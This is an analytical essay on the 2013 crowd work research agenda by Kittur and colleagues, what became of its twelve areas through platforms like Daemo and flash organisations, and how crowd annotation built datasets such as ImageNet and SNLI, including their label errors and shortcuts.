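The agenda began at CrowdCamp, a weekend workshop at a human-computer interaction conference in May 2012, where small groups tried out ideas. One group paid Mechanical Turk workers for photographs and stories about their lives. A participant who blogs as kaflurbaleen (2012) found the genuine responses "kind of bland" and thought that better prompts or seeing other people's stories might have helped. *Mentoring Crowd Workers* (2012) describes another group that asked workers to improve three deliberately ugly slides,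 to test whether mentoring would make their work better.

Michael Bernstein, one of the paper's eight authors, had already helped develop a similar vision. *Follow-Up to World of Workcraft* (2012) describes a future in which people with the right skills quickly form "flash teams" for projects that also serve as apprenticeships.

The paper began by asking whether we can foresee a crowd workplace "in which we would want our children to participate". Kittur told Carnegie Mellon University (2013) that he had asked himself a similar question when his daughter was born. Kittur and colleagues deliberately left "we" vague so that readers could apply their own values. The question is therefore good for starting a discussion but a poor test of success, because it sets no standard for pay or security.

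They also surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, 52 in the United States and 52 in India, all with more than 500 approved tasks. Each received $2 for comments and suggestions on the paper's twelve topics. The researchers dropped four incomplete or inconsistent responses, which left 100. The American workers had completed 9,019 tasks on average and the Indian workers 6,562. The survey was informal, and the paper quotes individual answers without counting how many people agreed with them. The survey also missed anyone who had tried the site and given up. It is therefore a useful source of complaints and ideas, but weak evidence of how common they were.

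### Where workers differ from processors

Kittur and colleagues, like von Ahn in his thesis, treated each worker as a processor. They compared a crowd labour market to a loosely coupled distributed computer, whose parts work largely on their own.

Engineers and managers face some of the same problems. An engineer assigns tasks to processors and reassigns them if a machine fails, much as a manager shares out work among staff. Both also have to put tasks in the right order. For example, somebody has to decide an article's structure before others can write its sections. The person in charge may not be able to specify every part in advance, because the parts can change as the work goes on.

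The comparison between workers and processors is limited because people have their own reasons for working. Processors are usually reliable and don't need to be motivated, but workers may do as little as they can get away with, or leave, and requesters have few ways to supervise or reward them. Workers can also learn, which makes training them worthwhile, and they can object to how a task is designed.

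Kittur and colleagues therefore combined ideas from computing with research on how organisations work. They argued that workers in a crowd managed by software would need to be able to stop and restart the process and to raise exceptions, the programming term for signals that a step can't go ahead as planned. CrowdForge's fixed outlines had not allowed this.

### The twelve research areas

The agenda has six areas on the work process, three on computation and three on the workers.

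| Group | Area | Problem | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Workflow | Voting on separate answers cannot produce work whose parts depend on one another. | Support open-ended jobs such as writing essays, composing music or planning a city. |
| Process | Task assignment | Workers spend too much effort looking for suitable tasks. | Match tasks to people's abilities and interests. |
| Process | Hierarchy | Crowds lack the management that coordinates large projects in firms. | Let someone be a worker on one job and a manager on another. |
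| Process | Real-time work | Crowd tasks can take hours or days. | Have specialists turn a napkin sketch into a tested design in an afternoon. |
| Process | Synchronous collaboration | Strangers may have only an hour to learn to work together. | Form effective teams quickly and find tasks that suit them. |
| Process | Quality control | At least 30 per cent of submissions may be poor. | Help people produce excellent work as well as filtering out bad work. |
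| Computation | Crowds guiding AIs | AI systems lack some human skills, and their designers often treat people's labels as simply true. | Build algorithms that take account of human biases and intuitions. |
| Computation | AIs guiding crowds | Errors grow as work passes from person to person. | Let software and workers teach each other and share control. |
| Computation | Platforms | Existing marketplaces limit what researchers can change. | Build new ones that are effective, efficient and fair. |
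| Workers | Job design | Many tasks are monotonous and seem to lead nowhere. | Give people a whole piece of work and explain why it matters. |
| Workers | Reputation | An approval rate gives little idea of what somebody can do. | Create better records without making hiring slow or exposing workers' identities. |
| Workers | Motivation | Requesters often assume that workers care only about small payments. | Design rewards for a wider range of motives. |

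These goals went well beyond what crowds could do at the time. Kittur and colleagues described workflows as "still quite brittle" and most successful with highly targeted tasks. They also knew of few ways to check open-ended or highly skilled work. Even on closed questions, agreement among workers might not mean an answer was right. One worker warned that people colluded on wrong answers to trick the system.

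Nobody had compared ways of organising crowds into hierarchies, or established whether management by algorithm was better than ordinary management. Workers did not necessarily want more management. One wrote that the lack of a hierarchy was among the most satisfying things about Mechanical Turk, because "Anyone can be their own boss."

Of the twelve areas, workers were least excited about crowds guiding AIs. Kittur and colleagues thought the workers might have good reason, since they could end up training machines to replace them. The paper doesn't quote any workers who gave this explanation.

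### Three next steps

The paper ends with three proposals that each combine several of these areas. One is to create career ladders, so that a newcomer could become a trusted worker, then an hourly contractor and finally an employee. Trusted workers could write the known-answer questions that requesters use to check other workers, test new tasks before they go live, and train or manage beginners. MobileWorks, a rival to Mechanical Turk, already promoted workers to management.

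A career ladder would need work records that people could take from one platform to another. It would also need enough senior posts. If one trusted worker supervised 20 beginners, for instance, fewer than one worker in 20 could hold such a post at any one time. The paper does not estimate how many people could move up.

Kittur and colleagues also proposed improving communication about tasks. They and the workers they surveyed had often seen poor work result from problems such as instructions that left out difficult cases or forms with bugs that made a task impossible to finish. Requesters also used trap questions that were more subjective than they realised, and then rejected honest answers. Kittur and colleagues called it a popular myth that poor work came largely from lazy, stupid or deceitful workers. They suggested templates based on successful tasks, trial runs by trusted workers, and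 feedback during or just after the work.

Workers also wanted to chat with requesters, but requesters would then have to be available during the work, which would remove much of the convenience of treating people as a software service. Still, this is probably the best supported of the three proposals, since Kittur's own experiment in rating Wikipedia articles had shown how much redesigning a task could reduce useless answers.

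The remaining proposal was for people to learn through the work. Writing tasks could be designed to improve workers' writing as well as produce text, and software could choose tasks that suited both the requester's needs and the skills a worker was trying to develop. Credentials would let other requesters recognise those skills. The researchers pointed to Duolingo as an early example of combining work with education.

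They also imagined using the resulting data to automate some simpler tasks. This could free people for more interesting work, but it might also remove the tasks beginners needed to learn. Beginners would then be unable to start a career in crowd work unless platforms found another way to train them.

### Complex work and good jobs

The technical aim was to accomplish complex work by having software divide it among novices, experts and algorithms. This assumes less than the claim that novices could do everything if the pieces were small enough. Experts can use judgment on large pieces, so a workflow that includes them doesn't have to divide the work as finely.

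The social aim was to give people better pay, more interesting work and a chance to advance. Kittur saw the two aims as connected. In the *New Scientist* article *Crowdsourcing grows up as online workers unite* (2013), he said "people will be paid more if what they do is more valuable". He also told Carnegie Mellon University that businesses would not get five minutes of the best people's time unless crowd work attracted them.

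But splitting up a job can also make the work less skilled. Kittur and colleagues warned of a new form of Taylorism, a style of factory management that divided jobs into simple, closely controlled steps. As tasks became smaller, requesters might replace skilled workers with unskilled ones, so a workflow could succeed technically by turning an editor's job into several worse ones. Transcription and copyediting were already moving to crowds.

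The conflict is especially clear in the paper's discussion of how much context to give workers. Workers who know what a job is for can find it more meaningful and decide whether to take part. But explanations take time, and requesters may want to protect private information or trade secrets. The art magazine springerin (2013) complained that Mechanical Turk workers often did not know what they were working on or who employed them. Kittur and colleagues raised the possibility that crowds could be used to locate dissidents, and a worker comparing two photographs of a face would have no way of knowing that this was the purpose.

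The total time spent learning the context also rises with the number of people who need it. If a job consists of 100 one-minute tasks and its purpose takes three minutes to understand, one person can do the whole job in 103 minutes. If 100 people do one task each and all read the explanation, the job takes 400 minutes of work. Leaving out the explanation cuts this to 100 minutes, so a requester who divides the work finely has a strong reason to tell people very little.

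The researchers wanted to balance these concerns but had no rule for doing so. They preferred to give each person a whole and identifiable piece of work, which would make the work more meaningful and easier to explain but would also mean dividing it less.

Closer monitoring raised a similar problem. oDesk, a freelance marketplace where one of the paper's authors worked, periodically took pictures of workers' screens. This helped requesters judge the quality of open-ended work, but the paper acknowledged that it also reduced workers' privacy and autonomy.

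### Criticism at the time

Some critics doubted that better tools would do much for workers who had so little power. In *Crowdsourcing grows up as online workers unite*, Trebor Scholz of the New School in New York argued that such efforts would achieve little without legal redress, and called for a transnational union. Kittur answered that workers needed promotions, bonuses and credentials they could carry between platforms, along with more valuable tasks.

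More valuable work can support higher pay but doesn't guarantee it. If many people can do the work and none can bargain, the requester or the platform may keep most of the gain. Kittur and colleagues recognised that labour regulation would be necessary for a good future, but considered many of these questions beyond the usual work of scientists and designers.

In *Being A Turker*, Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues (2014) repeated an earlier complaint that mainstream research looked for "better, cheaper and faster worker performance". In *Dynamics and governance of crowd work markets*, Silberman suggested that a better-designed market might not have needed so much research on quality control. Requesters could reject good work without consequences, so good workers might leave, which would lower the average quality. He wanted workers and employers to help make the market's rules. Kittur and colleagues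 also wanted better ways to report abusive requesters and saw the balance of power as central to platform design, but mostly looked to researchers and platforms to make the changes.

Silberman also objected to the possibility that the research would succeed technically. In a talk to the German union IG Metall, he warned that researchers were trying to crowdsource skilled jobs. He was pleased to hear that an attempt at Carnegie Mellon to produce science journalism this way "didn't work so well", probably referring to CrowdForge's news story. Kittur and colleagues had acknowledged that crowd work might displace existing workers, but hoped it would bring income to places with few jobs.

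Kurt Luther, who taught the paper at Virginia Tech in 2015, praised its ambition but thought ethics should come before the twelve areas or be part of each one. He also asked his students whether the proposals would simply recreate traditional jobs. To some extent they would, since the career ladder ends with the worker becoming an employee. That might suit workers who wanted security, but a firm that used crowds to avoid long-term commitments would have little reason to hire them.

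## What became of the 2013 agenda

Michael Bernstein led the most direct attempt to carry out the agenda. His group at Stanford built Daemo, a marketplace in which workers would help make the rules. By 2017, though, he and his colleagues were also arguing that fixed workflows, which much of the agenda relied on, could not handle very complex work.

### Daemo

Gaikwad blamed the problems of existing marketplaces on a lack of trust and an uneven division of power between workers and requesters in *Daemo* (2015). Whiting, Gamage and colleagues added in *Designing A Constitution for a Self-Governing Crowdsourcing Marketplace* that platform owners tended to make decisions alone, in the business interests of requesters. Daemo was to have a constitution that gave workers and requesters a say.

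The Stanford Crowd Research Collective, a large group, built it. The collective's paper on worker guilds has 28 authors, including Kristy Milland, who had worked on Mechanical Turk for years.

Daemo dealt with badly designed tasks by making requesters test each new task on a few workers before launching it. Requesters could use the workers' feedback to revise the instructions (*The Daemo crowdsourcing marketplace*, 2017). The 2013 agenda had suggested trial runs of this kind.

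Another of Daemo's features, Boomerang, was meant to make ratings more honest. On most platforms, a requester who gives a mediocre worker five stars avoids an argument and loses nothing, so nearly everyone gets a high score. Boomerang made ratings affect the people who gave them. The workers a requester had rated highly got the earliest access to that requester's next tasks, so a requester who flattered a careless worker was likely to get more careless work. Workers saw tasks from the requesters they had rated highly at the top of their list. In field experiments, both sides gave ratings closer to their private opinions. But the incentive depends on people expecting to deal with each other again, so a requester with only one batch to post has little reason to rate honestly.

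The guild experiment tried to replace the approval rate with the judgment of other workers. In *Crowd Guilds*, Whiting, Gamage and colleagues (2016) had members review one another's work without knowing whose it was, and used the reviews to certify each member's level. Over two weeks, these levels matched the measured quality of people's work better than ordinary ratings did. Two weeks was too short to find out whether requesters would pay higher-level workers more, which would have turned the levels into a career.

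Daemo never grew into a serious rival to Mechanical Turk. GEO's *Can Worker Coops Make Tech Sector More Equitable* describes it as a pilot programme, and the papers about it seem to stop in 2017.

### MobileWorks

MobileWorks, co-founded by Anand Kulkarni, who had worked on Turkomatic, was a company and had to find paying customers. It reached people in poorer countries through an interface designed for mobile phones, and it promoted workers to management based on their performance. Kittur and colleagues had no comparison with other ways of running a crowd, so these promotions are evidence that a platform could offer a career ladder, but not that the work improved.

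The company was one of the few businesses that shared the agenda's social aims. It later renamed itself LeadGenius and concentrated on finding potential customers for other firms' sales teams, a fairly narrow and predictable kind of work.

### Teams of hired experts

Bernstein's group also turned from anonymous workers to freelance professionals. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014), Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues linked designers, programmers and other specialists in a planned sequence of tasks, and reported that these "flash teams" needed half the work time of teams that managed themselves. *Flash Organizations* (2017), by Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, reported that the teams "kept failing" on more open-ended projects because nobody could fully split up the goals in advance. The researchers replaced them with flash organisations, which had roles, team leads and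 a procedure for changing the plan. Three leaders from outside the research group hired 93 people this way and spent $89,445 in all. Within six weeks they had an app for ambulance crews, a storytelling card game and a web portal for planning workshops. Outside experts judged the results to be of at least average quality. The study had no comparison group because it aimed to show that such organisations could work at all. Valentine and Bernstein have continued this work, which Stanford HAI's *Flash Teams* (2025) presents as a new model of collaboration.

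### What workers could not do under a workflow

In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) asked whether workflows were failing at complex work because nobody had designed a good enough one or because of something more basic. They conducted case studies of 22 workers in six crowd teams, each with a web development project and a workflow to follow. They examined the teams' chat logs, surveys and work to see what people did when the workflow no longer fit the project.

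The workflows helped with coordination, but they often kept people from changing course. According to *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), 1Cademy's study notes on the paper, workers could not adopt a better solution even when they had found one. Giving people steps they could finish alone also encouraged them to think about their own part rather than the finished product. According to further notes from 1Cademy (2021), if someone early in the sequence dropped out, everyone after them had to wait for a replacement. Since people at different stages rarely talked, an early design decision could also prove incompatible with later work. Teams organised by roles, whose members worked at the same time and talked to each other, found it easier to respond.

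This is a different problem from the errors that build up along a chain. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each has a one in ten chance of revealing something that requires a change to an earlier step. The original plan has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, chance of surviving. Having three people do every step would not help, because nobody has made a mistake. The plan was reasonable when its designer wrote it, but the work has shown that it was wrong.

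A worker who sees only one step may well notice that something is wrong, but can't tell what else has to change. The card game's leaders, for example, hired 12 poets to write a short poem for each card. The poems then needed a consistent tone, which no poet could have supplied by improving their own poems, so the leaders hired another poet to go through the whole set. The ambulance app needed bigger changes. User tests showed that the design had to accommodate severely injured patients, and the team leads proposed 15 new tasks, from the screens to debugging.

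The three flash organisations made 566 changes to their plans, and most came from people with a fairly wide view of the project. Team leads proposed about 68 per cent of them. Valentine and colleagues write that ordinary members proposed 22.4 per cent and the organisations' leaders 9.4 per cent, but their figures for the separate projects imply that these two numbers are swapped. If so, ordinary members proposed only about 53 changes, and none on the ambulance app. Team leads also had more authority, so the figures don't prove that people need to see the whole project to adapt a plan. Some workers, however, thought that the freedom to change the plan had become an excuse for not planning carefully.

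Six web projects cannot justify the word "ever" in the paper's title. The general claim relies on an argument from organisational research that all sufficiently complex work needs open-ended adaptation. Someone could accept this and still reply that a workflow can include steps for changing itself. 1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) lists some of the researchers' own suggestions, including a panic button for workers who think a task needs redesigning, a way to send work back to an earlier stage, and project managers to handle both.

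*Mechanical Novel* (2016) describes a system that went further in this direction. Workers reflected on a story and voted on a goal for improving it. The system then split that goal into small editing tasks, and the workers went back to the story to choose another goal. Readers rated the resulting stories above those from a workflow in which workers made one improvement after another. This is the best evidence that a crowd can change its own goals, but somebody still has to consider the whole story before each round, which would be much harder with a long report.

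Designers now also apply crowdsourcing workflows to language models. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) draws on 107 papers to help designers who link several calls to a model. For example, a designer who wants more varied ideas can use the old method of asking for several independent answers.

### What piecework suggests about the limits

Piecework pays people for each item they finish instead of for their time. In *Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework* (2017), Alkhatib, Bernstein and Levi used the history of piecework to ask how complex crowd work could become and how finely it could be divided.

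One of their cases is the nineteenth-century astronomer George Airy, who divided astronomical calculations into simple algebra and posted them to young men, paying for each piece. Two people did each calculation and another compared the answers. Airy dismissed the young men when they reached 23, and they struggled to find other work where their experience counted for much. Kittur and colleagues feared this combination of work that divides well and workers who have no career.

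Historically, employers could use piecework only where they could count the pieces and check them cheaply. Railway companies employed "efficiency experts" to set a standard time for each operation. Piecework did not suit scientific research, where nobody knows how many attempts a step will need. Paying by the piece also encourages people to produce a lot of poor work if quality is harder to measure than quantity.

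Software has removed part of this limit, because a platform can record every click. Alkhatib and colleagues concluded that human cognition now limits how far work can be split. People lose time switching between tasks, and some tasks make no sense without their context. A designer can't produce a good logo without understanding the client, however precisely the platform measures mouse movements. Judging the logo is also no easier than before, because it is partly a matter of taste. Alkhatib and colleagues found no compelling evidence in the history that crowd work would become much more complex than piecework had.

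The history of piecework is suggestive but doesn't settle the question. The share of metalworkers on piecework rose from 11 per cent in 1938 to 60 per cent in 1942, then fell to 8 per cent by 1961. One proposed reason for the fall is that complicated work is hard to judge, but others are better incentive schemes for teams and the movement of factories abroad. Bernstein also co-wrote both 2017 studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups would be.

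### The twelve areas in 2026

The verdicts below compare each hope with what people built or now use. "Met in another form" means the result exists, but it comes mostly from something other than a paid crowd.

| Area | Hope | Best result | Position in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Have crowds do open-ended work | Flash organisations designed products and software | Designers reuse crowd workflows for language models | Met in another form |
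| Task assignment | Match tasks to skills and interests | Flash organisations called on freelancers who had passed a skills test | Matching by skill is common for freelancers, by interest much less so | Partly met |
| Hierarchy | Let workers also manage | 22 of the 93 people in the flash organisations led teams | Valentine and Bernstein still promote expert teams | Partly met |
| Real-time work | Get skilled help at once | Crowds started within a second; experts joined in about 14 minutes | AI models answer many of the questions that went to crowds | Met in another form |
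| Synchronous collaboration | Turn strangers into a team quickly | Three flash organisations finished within six weeks | Mainly an approach for hired professionals | Partly met |
| Quality control | Help people do excellent work | Test runs on Daemo and peer review in guilds | Open-ended work still needs skilled reviewers | Partly met |
| Crowds guiding AIs | Teach software through human judgment | Large labelled datasets | Labelling has become an industry | Met |
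| AIs guiding crowds | Share control between software and workers | Chatbots and workers wrote Evorus's replies together | Research has moved towards people working with AI | Met in another form |
| Platforms | Build fairer marketplaces | Daemo, with its constitution | Papers about Daemo seem to have stopped in 2017 | Dropped |
| Job design | Give people whole, meaningful jobs | Flash organisations explained the project to each new member | Mechanical Turk closed without making this standard | Partly met |
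| Reputation | Record what people can do | Guild levels matched quality better than ratings did | Mechanical Turk's approval rates have no use after its closure | Partly met |
| Motivation | Reward more than speed and volume | Daemo's volunteers became authors of its papers | Pay and rejections are still central complaints | Partly met |

Some of these verdicts are open to argument. The attempt to build a marketplace that workers helped to govern is marked "dropped" because a series of papers ended, which is weaker evidence than a notice of closure. The hope for crowds guiding AIs included modelling people's biases instead of treating their labels as true, and that part is less complete than the growth of labelling suggests. The only area with an unqualified "met" is the one workers liked least in 2013.

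### Why so little of it lasted

One explanation is that splitting up complex work costs more than it saves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a specialist could do a job in ten hours at $30 an hour, for a total of $300. A requester instead divides it into 200 three-minute tasks for novices who earn $6 an hour, for a total of $60. If each task also takes three minutes to understand, the total doubles to $120. If three people do each task to guard against mistakes, it rises to $360, not counting pay for the person who designed the workflow. Halving the time needed to understand each task would reduce the total to $270, so whether splitting the work saves money depends heavily on how much context the work needs.

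The flash team results support a narrower version of this explanation. Dividing the work in advance saved time where the researchers could predict the steps, but failed where they couldn't. The flash organisations still divided their work, but into much bigger tasks, which on average took about five hours and cost $140.

Another explanation is that anonymous markets discourage workers from learning skills. A worker has little reason to spend a week learning a new one if the next requester sees only an approval rate. Flash organisations hired people who had passed a test lasting one to three hours, and paid them the hourly wage in their profiles. They could also pay someone to learn. When the ambulance project needed an expert in American medical privacy law and found none on the freelance site Upwork, its leader hired a security engineer in Egypt to study the subject. But flash organisations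 changed people's skills, pay, authority and tasks at once, so their success can't show how much anonymity mattered.

Platforms may also have had no reason to change. Amazon earned its fee on simple tasks, and volunteers at Turkopticon were already warning workers about bad requesters. As demand for labels grew, a platform could do well without offering workers a career. Boomerang and the guilds fit this explanation, because both worked in experiments and the main obstacle to their adoption seems to have been that no large marketplace wanted to use them.

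Finally, research prototypes rarely have an owner. A university group can finish a paper, but running a marketplace means years of handling payments, fraud and complaints. Daemo's volunteers could put a publication on their CVs, but would have had much less to show for keeping the site open. MobileWorks had an owner but still moved to a narrower business, so an owner may be necessary but isn't enough to keep a platform committed to the agenda.

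The technical failures probably have a different cause from the failures on reputation and careers. The early flash teams had skilled, decently paid people and software built for them, but still could not reach an open-ended goal by following a fixed plan. Anonymity and Amazon's indifference can't explain that, so the best explanation for the technical failures is the limits of advance planning. For reputation and careers, the more convincing explanation is that no platform had a reason to provide them.

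A better test would give equally skilled people the same pay and tools, and let only half of the teams change their plans. The requirements would stay the same in some projects and change unexpectedly halfway through in others. If teams with fixed plans did well on the stable projects and badly on the rest, even after counting the work of planning and checking, that would favour the explanation based on decomposition. To test the effect of anonymity, a marketplace could give some workers a lasting record and higher pay for proven skill, keep the tasks the same, and see which workers had improved after a year.

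The other two explanations need evidence from businesses. If a platform introduced guild levels and earned more from them, it would be hard to argue that platforms had no reason to change, and the lack of an owner would look more important. If several well-funded platforms tried guild levels and dropped them because requesters would not pay for better workers, another ten years of funding for Daemo would probably not have made much difference.

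## Annotation as the lasting success, 2008 to 2026

Crowds clearly met only one hope in the 2013 agenda, that of teaching software through human judgment. This work was already well under way when Kittur and colleagues wrote the agenda. It depended on annotation, which means attaching labels or judgments to data, usually to train or test a machine-learning model. Language researchers had traditionally paid experts for annotation, and the cost limited how much annotated data they could get.

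### Comparing non-experts with experts

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues chose five language tasks that experts had already labelled and collected ten answers to each question from Mechanical Turk workers.

| Task | Labels | Cost | Result with ten workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate headlines for six emotions and for how positive they are | 7,000 | $2.00 | Correlation of 0.69 with the experts, compared with 0.60 for a single expert |
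| Rate how similar two words are, such as "boy" and "lad" | 300 | $0.20 | Correlation of 0.952 with earlier ratings, compared with 0.958 in a previous study |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 8,000 | $8.00 | 89.7% correct (experts had agreed with each other 91% to 96% of the time) |
| Say which of two events in a text happened first | 4,620 | $13.86 | 94% correct |
| Choose which of three meanings "president" has in a passage | 1,770 | $1.76 | 99.4% correct |

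The 21,690 labels cost $25.82, or about 840 labels per dollar. In the last task, the workers' majority disagreed with the experts' label only once, and the workers were right, since the experts' label wrongly identified the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

Snow and colleagues concluded that it took four non-experts on average to match one expert. This figure comes only from the emotion ratings of news headlines, and the number varied widely by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger, but surprise took nine, and even ten could not match an expert on fear. The comparison also favours the group, because averaging cancels out individual quirks, and four experts would presumably have beaten one too. The study showed that a requester could easily afford enough workers to make up the difference in skill, not that each worker was as skilled as an expert.

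Some workers were also much better than others, so Snow and colleagues used questions with known answers to decide how much each vote should count. In a simple version of their method, a worker who is right with probability *p* gets a vote of weight log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time outvotes five people who are each right 60 per cent of the time. Weighting the votes raised accuracy by an average of 4 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the event-ordering task.

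They also trained a simple program to recognise emotions in headlines. On five of the seven ratings, a program trained on one set of non-expert labels did better on average than one trained on a single expert's labels. They suggested that this was because several workers had contributed to each non-expert set, which diluted any one person's bias. Both programs performed poorly, with average correlations below 0.14, so the result is weak evidence of how better models would behave.

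In all five tasks, workers gave a number or chose from a list. The study therefore supported using crowds for judgments that somebody had already turned into questions on a form, and most later annotation was of this kind.

### Building ImageNet

ImageNet applied the same approach to photographs on a far larger scale. Its builders wanted hundreds of pictures for each of tens of thousands of concepts in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy.

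The ImageNet team first tried hiring undergraduates. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, give the calculation that ruled this out. With 40,000 concepts, 10,000 candidate pictures for each and three people checking every picture, the job would take one person 600 million seconds at two pictures a second, or 19 years without a break. The team also considered having software do part of the work, but thought that a dataset made by machines could only match the best algorithms of the time. They used Mechanical Turk instead, with 49,000 workers from 167 countries between 2007 and 2010.

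*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how a program collected candidate images for each concept. It searched the web for the concept's WordNet synonyms, sometimes adding a broader term ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and repeated the search in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The searches returned an average of more than 10,000 candidates per concept. Only about one image search result in ten showed the right thing, so most of the work was rejecting images.

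A worker saw a set of candidate pictures with a definition of the concept and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained it. Harder concepts needed more votes. At least ten people voted on each picture in an initial sample, and the program used their votes to estimate how reliable each combination of votes was. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97 per cent chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83 per cent chance that it showed a Burmese cat. For each remaining picture, the program collected votes until the result was reliable enough.

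The yes-or-no question avoided a weakness of the ESP game, whose players tended to agree on everyday words such as "bird" and seldom on more specific ones such as "sparrow". ImageNet's researchers supplied the word, so workers didn't have to think of it. A later experiment shows how much this helped. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues had two people label pictures by choosing up to five of 1,000 categories. One person, who had practised on 500 pictures, missed the right category 5.1 per cent of the time. The other, who had practised on only 100, missed it 12 per cent of the time, and nearly half of those mistakes came from not noticing that the right category was on the list.

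Deng and colleagues had collected 3.2 million pictures for ImageNet by 2009, and by August 2014 it had 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories. An annual contest used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. In 2012, a neural network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did so well in the contest that many researchers switched to deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data. The best entries' error rate fell from 28 per cent in 2010 to about 3 per cent by the time the annual contests ended. Li and Deng list the return of neural networks among the outcomes they had not expected.

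The contest also needed boxes drawn around objects, which were harder to check by voting because two people rarely draw exactly the same box. Russakovsky and colleagues therefore had one worker draw a single box, another check it, and a third check whether any object still lacked one. In a test on ten categories, 99.2 per cent of the boxes were accurate. The workflow resembles Soylent's, but its checkers had a much clearer standard than Soylent's voters because they judged whether a box fit tightly around the object.

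### How many of the labels were wrong

ImageNet's builders thought very few of its labels were wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test pictures from the ImageNet contest and found five labelling mistakes, an error rate of 0.3 per cent. Later audits found many more mistakes in the validation set, the 50,000 pictures that researchers commonly use to compare models.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to pick out 5,440 suspicious labels and showed each to five Mechanical Turk workers. For 2,916 labels, or 5.8 per cent of the whole test set, fewer than three workers agreed with the original. This is probably an underestimate, because nobody checked the labels the software had passed. The workers agreed on a single better label for only 1,428 of these 2,916 pictures. For many of the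 others, they thought that both suggested labels were right or that neither was, or they could not agree.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, went through the whole set with seven annotators they had trained. They put the error rate at about 12 per cent, including the 3.8 per cent of pictures that contain nothing from the 1,000 categories. They also found that a third of the pictures deserved more than one label.

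The gap between 0.3 and 12 per cent is far too large to be due to chance in a sample of 1,500. Some of it probably comes from stricter definitions and better knowledge. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper actually showed a sidewinder, a nearly identical American snake. Volkov and colleagues blame many of the dataset's problems on its reliance on workers with very little training.

The missing labels have a different cause. The researchers asked workers only whether each picture showed the object named in the search that had found it. A worker who confirmed that a picture showed a computer mouse was correct even if it also showed a keyboard, a desk and a telephone, but those other objects went unlabeled. The way the researchers divided the work therefore determined which labels the dataset would lack.

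Mistakes also spread to newer tests. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that models tend to get wrong, and found that 32 per cent of the 5,464 pictures it could match to the new annotations had no correct label. Selecting pictures that models get wrong also selects mislabeled ones. If, for example, 12 per cent of labels were wrong, and a model disagreed with 60 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the correct ones, wrong labels would account for 45 per cent of the model's apparent failures.

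### Why labelling suited the crowd

Even with these mistakes, ImageNet did what its builders wanted, while projects that had crowds write essays mostly did not. The main difference is that ImageNet's items are independent. A worker can decide whether one picture shows a whippet without seeing any others, and nobody has to join the answers into a whole.

Annotation tasks reuse the same question. ImageNet needed only one question per category and could use it thousands of times, so designing a good form took little effort compared with the work it produced. Because the answers come from a short list, a program can count votes, compare workers and stop collecting answers once enough of them agree, which it can't do with essays.

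Mistakes also matter less in annotation than in a chain of dependent steps, where one mistake can spoil the whole job. If workers label 20 separate pictures with 95 per cent accuracy, the requester gets about 19 good labels, and a model can often learn from those despite the bad one. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes a check of ImageNet's training pictures in which a model's predictions matched about 90 per cent of the labels. Some of the other labels may be wrong, but networks trained on these pictures still became very good at recognising objects.

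This tolerance has limits, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over a large dataset, but a model can learn mistakes that follow a pattern. Northcutt and colleagues found that on mislabeled pictures, larger networks predicted the wrong label more often than smaller ones, and the corrected label less often. Wrong labels also do more harm in a test than in training, because they can make a correct answer count as a failure.

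The question put to annotators was also less fixed than it seemed. Volkov and colleagues had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, since earlier studies had described ImageNet's problems. But their annotators kept finding cases that the guidelines didn't cover, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, and the team had to revise its definitions repeatedly. The team could do this because the seven annotators talked to each other and to the researchers. On Mechanical Turk, a worker who noticed such a problem usually had no way to change the question for everyone else. Labelling therefore has a milder form of the problem that defeated fixed workflows, and a dataset can still be useful when some of its definitions are poor.

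### Shortcuts in language datasets

Labelling becomes much harder to control when workers have to write the data. In the sentence task in Snow and colleagues' study, workers judged existing pairs of sentences. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which Bowman and colleagues published in 2015, covers the same kind of question, but its Mechanical Turk workers read a photograph's caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. They produced about 570,000 pairs.

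Writing a false sentence many times a day is tedious, and workers found shortcuts, such as adding a word like "nobody" or saying that the people in the photograph were sleeping. Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a simple program could choose the right one of the three labels 67 per cent of the time without seeing the caption, compared with about a third of the time by guessing. A model could therefore score well by learning the workers' habits while learning little about how the two sentences were related.

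Voting could not catch this fault, because it lay in a pattern across thousands of sentences that nobody could see by looking at one pair. Each sentence was a good answer to its own question. When Bowman and colleagues had other workers check about a tenth of the pairs, at least three of the five judges agreed on a label 98 per cent of the time.

Question-answering data had a similar problem. For the Stanford Question Answering Dataset of 2016, workers read a paragraph from Wikipedia and wrote questions whose answers appeared in it. They were encouraged to use their own words, but people easily borrow phrasing from a paragraph in front of them. A model could often find the answer by looking for the sentence that shared the most words with the question. In 2017, Jia and Liang added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. The average score of sixteen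 models fell from 75 to 36 per cent.

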